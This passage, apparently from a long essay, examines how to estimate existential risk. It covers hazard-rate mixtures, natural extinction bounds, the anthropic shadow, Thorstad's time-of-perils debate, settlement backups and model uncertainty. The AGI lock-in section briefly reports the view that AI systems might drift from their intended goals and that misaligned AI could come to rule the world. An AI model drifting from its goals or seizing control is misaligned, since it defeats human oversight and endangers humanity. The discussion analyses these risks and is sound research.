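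Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give less than 0.1% credence to a rate r of one in a million or lower, assuming that humanity survives the next thousand years and settles other stars. Even with only 0.1% credence in settlement, risk reduction comes out 47 times better. Tarsney sets only a minimum credence at one point, without specifying a full distribution for r, because the result would depend too much on the shape of its tails. This makes the calculation easier to defend, but the conclusion still depends on a one in a million chance of an enormous payoff. Tarsney is uneasy about that and leaves open whether anyone should act on such small probabilities.

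### A falling estimate and a falling hazard

In the worked example, the estimated risk per century falls from 9% to 0.0025% although the true risk never changes. Weitzman shows that an effective rate of this kind falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the credences held at that moment. In the example, it falls fastest around the twenty-first century, when the credences are evenly split, at about a quarter of a percentage point per century.

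The actual hazard can also fall, for instance because people build better defences, and this is easy to confuse with a fall in an observer's estimate of it. Ord gives the example of a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope. The atom doesn't become more stable as it ages, but the longer it has lasted, the longer an observer should expect it to last.

Demographers face this problem with whole populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may gradually reform, or some may have reformed before release while the others never will and soon go back to prison. In their numerical illustration, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 6% per period and the rest have 1%. The hazard for the whole group falls from 5% to 1.4% after 75 periods. Manton (1986) describes an earlier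 model by Vaupel, Manton and Stallard in which such differences vary continuously. A single hidden quantity, which they named frailty, represents everything that makes some people likely to live longer than others.

The combined hazard can fall and then rise. If the high-risk group has a constant hazard and the other group's hazard slowly rises, the combined hazard falls as the high-risk members drop out, then starts to rise. Someone who watched only the early part would see a steady decline, although nobody's own risk had gone down.

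Vaupel and Yashin also show that saving frail children can raise death rates among the old, because more frail adults reach old age, even though no individual is worse off. Something similar applies to humanity. Suppose emergency measures removed all risk for the next twenty centuries. Humanity would be certain to survive them, so its survival would be no evidence of how dangerous the world is without such measures. If the measures then ended, the risk for the following century would be 9%, compared with 5.2% if humanity had survived those twenty centuries without them.

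A recent dispute about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, concerns the same ambiguity. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how often agents complete tasks that take humans different lengths of time. In 2025 Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. He abandoned this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. A value below 1 for the curve's shape parameter, k, normally indicates a falling hazard. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

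Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. Because tasks differ in difficulty, a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if each task's hazard is constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53.

Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the explanations. If a task has a constant hazard λ and takes t minutes, two independent attempts both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of completing one task twice as long. This still holds after averaging over tasks of different difficulty, so the probability of two successes at a given length should equal the probability of one success at twice that length. If the two probabilities match at more than twice the length, that suggests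 a falling hazard, and a match at less than twice the length suggests a rising one.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses found a model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest a rising hazard. The newer release is less clear, because the effect is no longer statistically significant when Zhao keeps only the tasks for which METR had measured human times. The test also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties, so even a clear result might mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for humans.

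Humanity gets only one attempt, so this test can't be run for existential risk. It isn't needed to estimate the chance of surviving to a given date, since both explanations can give the same survival curve. But they can imply vastly different values for making one century safe.

Two versions of the worked example give an expected future of about 100,000 centuries. In the first, the risk is constant at one of the two levels and nobody knows which. In the second, everyone knows the risk, and it falls along the path in the last column of the table. If the hazard falls, removing all the risk from the coming century multiplies the chance of reaching each later century by 1/0.91 and adds about 9,900 centuries to the expected future. If the rate is constant but unknown, removing that risk adds exactly one century, because humanity then faces the same risk as before, a hundred years later.

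### Independent and rising risks

Using a mixture assumes that whatever makes the rate high or low persists. Suppose instead that each century's risk is drawn independently, with a 90% chance of being 10% and a 10% chance of being one in a million. Surviving one century then gives no information about the risk in the next, and the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 0.91¹⁰⁰, or 0.008%. In that case the average rate is the right one to use, and the thousandfold higher chance of survival that the mixture gave disappears.

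Real risks probably lie between these extremes. Adding a known, independent risk of 1% a century to both rates in the original example lowers the chance of surviving a hundred centuries from 10% to 3.7%. Weitzman considers rates that drift back towards a common average. If they drift very slowly, the lowest rate still dominates for some centuries, but not over much longer periods.

Hazard rates may also rise, for example if new technologies keep bringing new dangers. If the rise is moderate, the estimated rate still falls. Ord shows this for a hazard that grows as any fixed power of time, with an unknown multiplier that could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard grows in direct proportion to time, for example, the estimated rate after long survival is about 2/t. The hazard increases every year, but each further year of survival lowers the likely value of the multiplier by more than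 enough to offset the increase. Exponential growth is too fast for the estimate to keep falling. If the hazard grows by 1% a year from an unknown starting level, the estimate settles at about 1% a year.

Ord adds that the estimate can keep falling towards zero only if the person allows for rates arbitrarily close to zero. If they are certain that the risk will always exceed some fixed level, their estimate of humanity's chance of survival can't be higher than it would be at that level, however they divide their credence among higher rates.

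### How much credence very low rates deserve

Over a billion years, the mixture's survival probability depends almost entirely on the credence in very low hazard rates. The table shows the chance of lasting a billion years if someone starts from the Lindy answer of 0.001% but moves some of their credence to a constant low rate.

| Credence moved to the low rate | One in 100 million a year | One in a billion a year | One in 10 billion a year |
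|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.0010% | 0.37% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.0014% | 3.7% | 9% |

Moving 10% of the credence to a rate of one in 10 billion a year raises the chance of survival about nine thousandfold, from 0.001% to 9%. Moving the same credence to the worked example's low rate of one in 100 million a year makes almost no difference.

There are several neutral ways to spread credence over hazard rates, and they give very different answers. Spreading it evenly over the rates themselves leads to the Lindy rule and a 0.001% chance of lasting another billion years. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1% a year down to one in a trillion, makes a rate between one in a million and one in 10 million as likely as one between 1% and 0.1%. After updating on 10,000 years of survival, this gives a 35% chance of lasting another billion years. The chance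 falls to 2% if the range stops at one in a billion a year, and neither range is obviously right.

Humanity's survival so far can rule out high rates but hardly distinguishes between low ones. Someone evenly split between annual rates of one in 100 million and one in 10 billion should raise their credence in the lower rate from 50% to only 50.0025% after another 10,000 years without a catastrophe. Yet the chance of surviving a billion years is 0.0045% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower. A strong preference for either rate has to come from arguments about whether humanity could bring the risk down that far and keep it there.

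## How low the risk per century could fall

Humanity could have some chance of surviving for ever even if every future century carried some risk, provided that the risk fell fast enough. Suppose the risks in successive centuries are h₁, h₂ and so on, all below 100%. The chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

and as n grows, this tends to a number above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + … is finite. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum, so a sum that grows without limit drives it to zero. In the other direction, 1 − h is at least e^(−2h) for any risk up to 50%, so a finite sum keeps the product above zero.

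The table shows the chance of survival for four ways in which a risk of 10% this century might continue.

| Risk in century k | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by k^1.1 | 76% | 51% | 42% | 34% |
| 10% divided by k | 74% | 37% | 19% | 0 |
| 10% in every century | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

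If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the risks add up to 20%, and nearly all the danger is over within a few centuries. Eubanks expresses such a total as the number of periods at the initial risk that would add up to it. Here that number is two, so the chance of surviving for ever is about the same as the chance of surviving two centuries at 10% risk each (0.9² = 0.81).

If the risk in century k is 10%/k, the sum of these risks grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 1.7 after ten million centuries, or a billion years. The chance of survival is still 19% at that point. It halves each time the period becomes about a thousand times longer, so it tends to zero. The Lindy rule also makes eventual extinction certain, because its hazard falls in proportion to 1/t.

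Dividing by k^1.1 instead of k makes the sum finite. Over the first thousand years, the two patterns give survival probabilities only two percentage points apart, so nobody could tell from experience which one held. Over a billion years, survival depends more on the size of the total risk than on whether that total would stay finite for ever. For example, a permanent extra risk of one in 100 million a century rules out surviving for ever, but it lowers each of the billion-year survival probabilities by only about a tenth.

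### The record of natural extinction risk

Humans have lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases for a very long time, which limits how dangerous these can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and has faced a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving 200,000 years was e^(−200,000μ). They then looked for rates that would make this survival far less likely than it would be at a very low rate of one in 100 million per year.

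If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million. This gives modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 and near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts two million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, the one-in-ten threshold gives a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. Per century, 1 in 14,000 a year is a risk of 0.7%, 1 in 87,000 is 0.11%, and 1 in 870,000 is 0.011%.

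This method covers even hazards that nobody has discovered. Adding up the known hazards would miss those, but it is a useful check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about every six million years, and that flood basalts, huge eruptions that geologists have linked to mass extinctions, come every 20 to 30 million years. Fossil estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. That is well below the two bounds for *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the 1 in 870,000 for the whole genus. Large supervolcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, since one recent estimate puts them 17,000 years apart. But the worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and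 after it.

A natural risk of 0.011% a century is small next to Ord's one in six for this century, but it is much too high for humanity to be likely to survive a billion years. At that rate, about 1 in 870,000 a year, the total hazard over a billion years would be about 1,150, while even a 1% chance of survival requires a total of no more than 4.6. The true natural rate may be far below the bound, and technology might lower it further, but the record doesn't show either.

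The bounds also cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. We can't infer how often a nuclear war would kill everyone from two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand causes extinction, the lower odds imply an extinction risk in 1962 more than four times their most cautious bound.

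*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives a rule that estimates the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened in n years as 1/(3n). For 200,000 years without extinction, the estimate is about 1 in 600,000. Nuclear weapons were 77 years old when Baum wrote, so the rule gives 1 in 231 for them. This estimate is higher because the record is shorter, too short to rule out a high risk. It isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous, since the rule would give the same estimate for a harmless invention of the same age.

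Baum also thinks the bound understates the danger from natural hazards today. An eruption that scattered bands of hunter-gatherers could survive might bring down a global economy that depends on trade and electricity. Baum is concerned with any catastrophe that greatly lowers civilisation's long-term value, including a collapse without recovery. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the same formula with n = 10,000 gives 0.3% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a natural disease could pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had multiplied the risk at least 14 times, which would make most of it man-made. But classifying the risk as man-made doesn't address Baum's worry about its size.

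### Whether survivors can trust the record

Nobody could find a past human extinction in the geological record, because nobody would be there to look. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In an earlier paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that if intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long can't even rule out that a typical planet's neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

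Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much such an effect could change their bounds. They added a step that early humans had to pass before anyone could study the question, such as the invention of language or science, and counted only histories in which humans passed it before going extinct. If the step happens at a constant random rate, the bound of 1 in 14,000 rises to at most 1 in 12,000, and 1 in 87,000 rises to at most about 1 in 53,000, however low that rate is. The rise is limited because a high extinction rate would leave observers only in histories where the step came early. For example, if extinction usually came within a thousand years and the step normally took a million, the few observers would typically find a record of about a thousand years, not 200,000.

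The bounds fail if the step always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, since every observer would then find a long record whatever the extinction rate. The authors think this is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in 500 million. To believe that humanity survived despite such a rate, a person would have to think it even less likely that science could have developed much sooner. They also note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

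Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the worry more completely. He argues that people's credences should depend on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. In his main example, there is an unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation, and a known chance that any given eruption kills everyone. Someone in a late generation tries to estimate P from the geological record.

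Suppose each eruption has a 50% chance of being fatal, and the record shows 11 eruptions in 100 generations. Two hypotheses are that P is 11.1% and that it is 20%.

1. At 11.1%, the risk of extinction is 5.6% per generation, and at 20% it is 10%. Surviving 100 generations is therefore 124 times as likely at the lower rate.
2. Among histories in which everyone survives, eruptions are rarer than P, because the fatal ones are missing. The expected number is about 6 at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one. Given survival, finding 11 eruptions favours the higher rate by 6.7 to 1.
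3. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 124/6.7, or about 18 to 1. This is exactly what someone would get from 11 heads in 100 tosses of a coin.

On Thomas's reading, people who believe in the shadow consider only step 2. The bias they describe exists if we take survival as given, but survival is also evidence for a low rate, and the two effects cancel out.

This reply requires that people treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. In comments on a forum post about Rose (2024), which has the same title as the paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a reader called trammell checks this using the two best-known principles for reasoning about one's own existence. Trammell imagines a world that lasts at most two years, where the yearly risk is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Under both principles, someone alive in the second year should give a 36% credence to the higher risk,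 just as they would if the risk were of rain and they had seen a dry year. The principles can disagree slightly in more complicated cases, such as those with several inhabited planets. Trammell says that keeping the full shadow would require a principle under which reaching the second year was no evidence at all, and doesn't think anyone defends one.

So the natural bound seems sound within its limits. Natural risk is almost certainly below 0.7% a century, so anyone who thinks the total risk is now 20% a century must believe that it has risen about thirtyfold or more. On that view, the risk per century has changed enormously at least once, although this alone doesn't show that it will ever fall.

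### Why pessimists need the risk to fall

Most people who think existential risk is very high also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that these beliefs pull against each other. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century is worth the same amount v, the risk is always r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is

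(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get the value of this century and everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

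f × r × v/r = f × v

and r cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also means that the people saved have less of a future. Even removing the whole of this century's risk is worth only v.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue a larger value:

- Measuring the cut in percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%.
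- If later centuries are worth more, the gain rises, but it rises much more for optimists. When value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and nearly 50,000v at 0.2%.
- Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v if the risk starts at 20%. Cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45v.

The remaining possibility is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

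f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

where V is the value of the safe future. The first term is never more than v, so any large value has to come from the second. It contains the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20% a century. The first three rows are from Thorstad, and the last applies the same formula to a much lower risk.

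| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

The algebra is right, and it shows that a high estimate of today's risk isn't enough to make reducing it astronomically valuable. The pessimist also has to expect the risk to become very low after a short dangerous period. Thorstad doubts this because pessimists usually base their view on how destructive technology has become, and future technology will be far more powerful.

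### Replies to Thorstad

Ord's one in six and the median of 19% from a 2008 conference, which Thorstad also cites, are estimates for the period up to 2100, not rates per century. Each therefore provides only the first factor in the product. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that not all risks need recur. People face the risk of an asteroid strike for as long as they live on Earth, but some dangers may come only once, as humanity passes through a transition, and others may not exist at all. If superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, for example, people don't need luck to avoid a catastrophe from it in any century.

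Constant risk is also a much stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who is sure that the risk will always be 20% a century must give humanity about a one in five billion chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Such extreme confidence about the distant future needs as much support as a confident prediction of safety. The model is harmless as a simplification, but it can't serve as a default that puts the burden of proof on everyone who rejects it.

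A gradual fall in risk can also make reducing this century's risk much more valuable. If the future can last a billion years, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 90,000v when the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, as in the opening table. It is worth about 23,000v when the risk is 10%/k in century k, even though the sum of those risks grows without limit. With a constant risk of 10% per century, it is worth 0.1v.

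*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a modest credence in lasting safety is enough, and suggests 5% or 10%. Suppose someone assigns a 5% probability to the risk falling to one in a million per century after two more perilous centuries, and 95% to it staying at 20%. Averaging over the two possibilities makes the same intervention worth about 800v, nearly all of it from the 5% case. With a credence of 0.5%, it is still worth 80v. When a commenter asked why the figure should be 5% instead of 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low.

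Thorstad generally answers, as in his exchange with Keys, that such credences need supporting arguments. His 2022 paper examines the available arguments and finds that each supports a fall in risk that is too small or comes too late. His demand for arguments is fair, but a credence of 0.01% in lasting safety would need one too. Although weak arguments for safety are a reason not to be confident of it, they don't by themselves justify near-certainty that it will never come.

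### Wisdom and wealth

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its own power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire patience, prudence and other virtues. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen or how far it would reduce the risk, and he tries to quantify the effect of one virtue, unity. A country that protects only its own citizens ignores most of the harm from a global catastrophe. But uniting everyone would multiply what is at stake by only twenty for a country with 5% of the world's people, and by less than seven for China or India, which each have more than 15%. Even a twentyfold reduction would only lower the risk from 20% to 1% a century, the top row of the table above.

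Risk needn't fall in proportion to concern about the stakes. A small increase in concern could lead to a treaty that almost completely removed a danger, and a large increase could achieve nothing. But the calculation shows why a general hope for better values doesn't justify a risk estimate of one in a million.

Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential risk and growth* models a society that divides its workers and scientists between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety output. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move resources into safety. Under certain conditions, mainly that consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety lowers it, the best policy makes the risk fall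 exponentially. The risks over all future time then add up to a finite total, so humanity would have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

Thorstad has two main objections. First, consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry more about engineered pandemics and AI, where the danger comes from the technology itself. Safety research can also create risks. Ord, for example, thinks that developing ways to deflect asteroids could be a mistake, because the same methods could steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Second, the model describes what society ought to do, but safety benefits every country and the distant future, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. The model gives a mechanism by which risk could keep falling, which the appeal to wisdom lacks, but it gives little reason to expect that governments will follow the best policy.

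### Independent settlements and shared crises

Humanity could lower the risk by spreading across many settlements, even if people became no wiser. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any century, and the survivors rebuild whatever is lost. If the settlements fail independently, the chance of losing all N of them in the same century is 0.1ᴺ. With nine settlements, that chance is one in a billion, which gives a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

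Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time for survival to be possible forever. In this example, adding one settlement each time elapsed time grows tenfold makes the risk fall as 1/k, the borderline case from the opening table. Adding settlements slightly faster makes the sum of the risks finite.

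Some correlation between the failures does little harm. If half the settlements always share the same fate and the rest are independent, 16 settlements are as safe as nine independent ones. A single risk that threatens all of them is far worse. With a shared risk of 0.01% a century, the chance of lasting a billion years falls from 99% to e^(−1,000), and building more settlements doesn't help. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice. Some come from the backup scheme itself, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies.

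Cotton-Barratt's population model, in which the number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, has the same structure. A line dies out only if the lines of all its children die out, so the chance q that it ever does so satisfies

q = e^(1.1 × (q − 1))

The relevant solution is 0.824, which gives the 18% chance for a single line. With ten founders the chance rises to 86%, and a large population is almost sure to last, because it dies out only if every founder's line fails separately. But if each generation also has a 1% chance of a crisis that kills everyone, the chance of lasting 1,000 generations is at most 1 in 23,000, whether the population starts at 100 or eight billion.

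The result also depends on the average number of descendants staying above 1. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, most demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100, perhaps permanently. With an average of 0.9 descendants, the expected population would drop from eight billion to one person in about 216 generations. People would probably respond to low birth rates over such a long period, but the model's optimistic result still depends on an assumption about fertility as well as on independence.

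How much space settlement would help depends on which disasters could reach every settlement. Thorstad accepts that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century. A pathogen or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Settlements around other stars would be safer, since even light takes years to travel between them, but Thorstad expects that establishing them would take many millennia. If it took 5,000 years and the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving until then.

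### Stable institutions and lock-in

Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine it in the most detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

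Past governments have fallen to invaders or rebels, lost their founders' aims when a new generation took over, or changed as technology favoured new values. An institution run by AI systems could avoid most of this if it began with overwhelming military and economic power. Its staff wouldn't age, and it could keep copies of its goals in many places. Majority voting between copies, as in Christiano's computers, would correct errors in storage and calculation. The extra hardware needed to keep the chance of an error constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

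This kind of error correction works only if the errors are independent. If every copy has the same mistaken goal, they will all vote for the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that AI systems might change their goals as they learn. They suggest resetting the systems often to a well-tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and asking copies with different backgrounds to judge the same question. These measures should catch random drift but would be less reliable against an argument that persuaded every copy, so Finnveden and colleagues add that a cautious institution could stop investigating new ideas altogether. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

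The scheme assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals. If they can't, the authors think AI systems with other goals will probably rule the world. In that case, the technology meant to end the time of perils would have caused the catastrophe.

A world government without AGI could also remove some shared risks, such as wars between great powers. But it would still depend on human officials and on each generation handing over power peacefully. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that less capable AI, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability, but nearly all their arguments rely on AGI.

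They also observe that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will eventually end up in one. Extinction is one such state, so what matters is which comes first. Suppose each century brings a 20% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives it, a 5% chance of reaching a state in which the risk is negligible. The chance of reaching that state before going extinct is

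(0.8 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 1/6

A person can therefore be very pessimistic about every century before humanity reaches lasting safety and still put the chance of reaching it at 17%. If the chance of reaching it is only 0.1% per century, the overall chance falls to 0.4%.

Some of these stable states would be terrible. A permanent dictatorship might protect humanity from extinction for a billion years but would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. If half of the stable outcomes were like that, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would be 1/12, half the 1/6 chance of avoiding extinction.

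## The chance that the model itself is wrong

Every calculation so far gives the chance of survival if its assumptions are right. The one in six chance of reaching lasting safety, for instance, holds only if the assumed risks per century are correct and a state of negligible risk is possible. Anyone who uses such a figure should also allow for the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken, which can matter more than the figure itself when the figure is extreme.

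Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make the allowance. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An expert report gives only P(X given A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Readers who find the argument very solid might still give it a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This brings the total chance of catastrophe to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would almost certainly be because the report was wrong.

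Calling a catastrophe impossible sets only the first term to zero, so the chance that the model is wrong still adds to the estimate. This correction hardly matters for moderate estimates. Adding one in 100,000 doubles an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%, but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

One objection is that a flawed argument is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value would be higher than an extremely low estimate. The same reasoning lowers estimates extremely close to 1.

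### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a model, from model uncertainty, which concerns its form. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out slips in the arithmetic and failures of the background theory. They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C). This gives

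P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model would include the asteroid's position, speed and mass as parameters, along with decisions such as whether to ignore the pull of the other planets. The astronomer would then do the calculation. P(C) is unconditional because an arithmetic mistake is equally likely whether or not the theory is true.

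All three parts have failed in serious work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

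Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in a theory and 99% confident in a model based on it, and the calculation has 30 steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of error. There is then a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) that the calculation is correct, and a 96% chance that the whole argument is sound.

Many slips barely change the answer, so the remaining 4% is not the chance that the conclusion is badly wrong. P(not A) and P(X given not A) must therefore refer to the same kind of flaw. Someone who counts every rounding error as a flaw will get a high P(not A), but should also accept that most flawed arguments still reach roughly the right conclusion. Combining the high rate of trivial errors with the danger from a fundamental one exaggerates the risk.

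### How often confident work is wrong

Ord and colleagues base their rough estimate of P(not A) on retractions. A study of the medical database MEDLINE found about six retractions per 100,000 papers. It estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than this, because a journal retracts a paper only if someone notices the flaw. But some retractions are for misconduct, and medicine may have a higher error rate than physics.

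*Probing the Improbable* bases its estimate of how often analysts make arithmetic mistakes on hospitals, where staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. It assumes that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggests a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. Published science also contains errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying.

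*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) provides much better evidence on how far to trust very small calculated probabilities. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared measurements of the same quantity. Each measurement had a standard uncertainty, a margin that should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. If the errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in only about one in 1.7 million comparisons.

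| Measurements compared | Differ by more than 5 uncertainties | Differ by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.00006% | about 1 in 10²³ |
| Stable particles | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Particle physics as a whole | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 4.2% |

Even for stable particles, which physicists can measure unusually well, large disagreements between measurements are about 12,000 times as common as the bell curve implies. Under the bell curve, a disagreement of ten times the stated uncertainty should be vastly rarer than one of five times, but in particle physics as a whole it is only six times rarer. The extreme cases mostly reflect mistakes and effects that nobody had considered. These rates don't show how often a scientific conclusion is false, because a measurement can miss by ten times its stated uncertainty and still be wrong by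 only a tiny fraction of a percent.

Linch's error rates in AGB's thread, such as 15% for political experts who were utterly confident, are rougher evidence. Arguments about humanity's next 10,000 years are more like those political forecasts than particle physics. Nobody can repeat the measurement or check the result, and the people making the estimates rarely learn that they were wrong. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw would be an optimistic estimate for most of these arguments.

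Credences below one in a thousand can still be justified. Ord and colleagues cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million. *Advancing Certainty*, an essay defending very high confidence, mocks the argument that no one could make a million equally confident statements without a mistake. At one statement every ten seconds, this would take almost four months without sleep, so any mistakes might be due only to exhaustion. That is a fair objection to the test, but fatigue can also cause mistakes in risk reports, and a mistake can invalidate a calculation whatever its cause.

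### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start running in 2008. Critics feared that such machines might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted all ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

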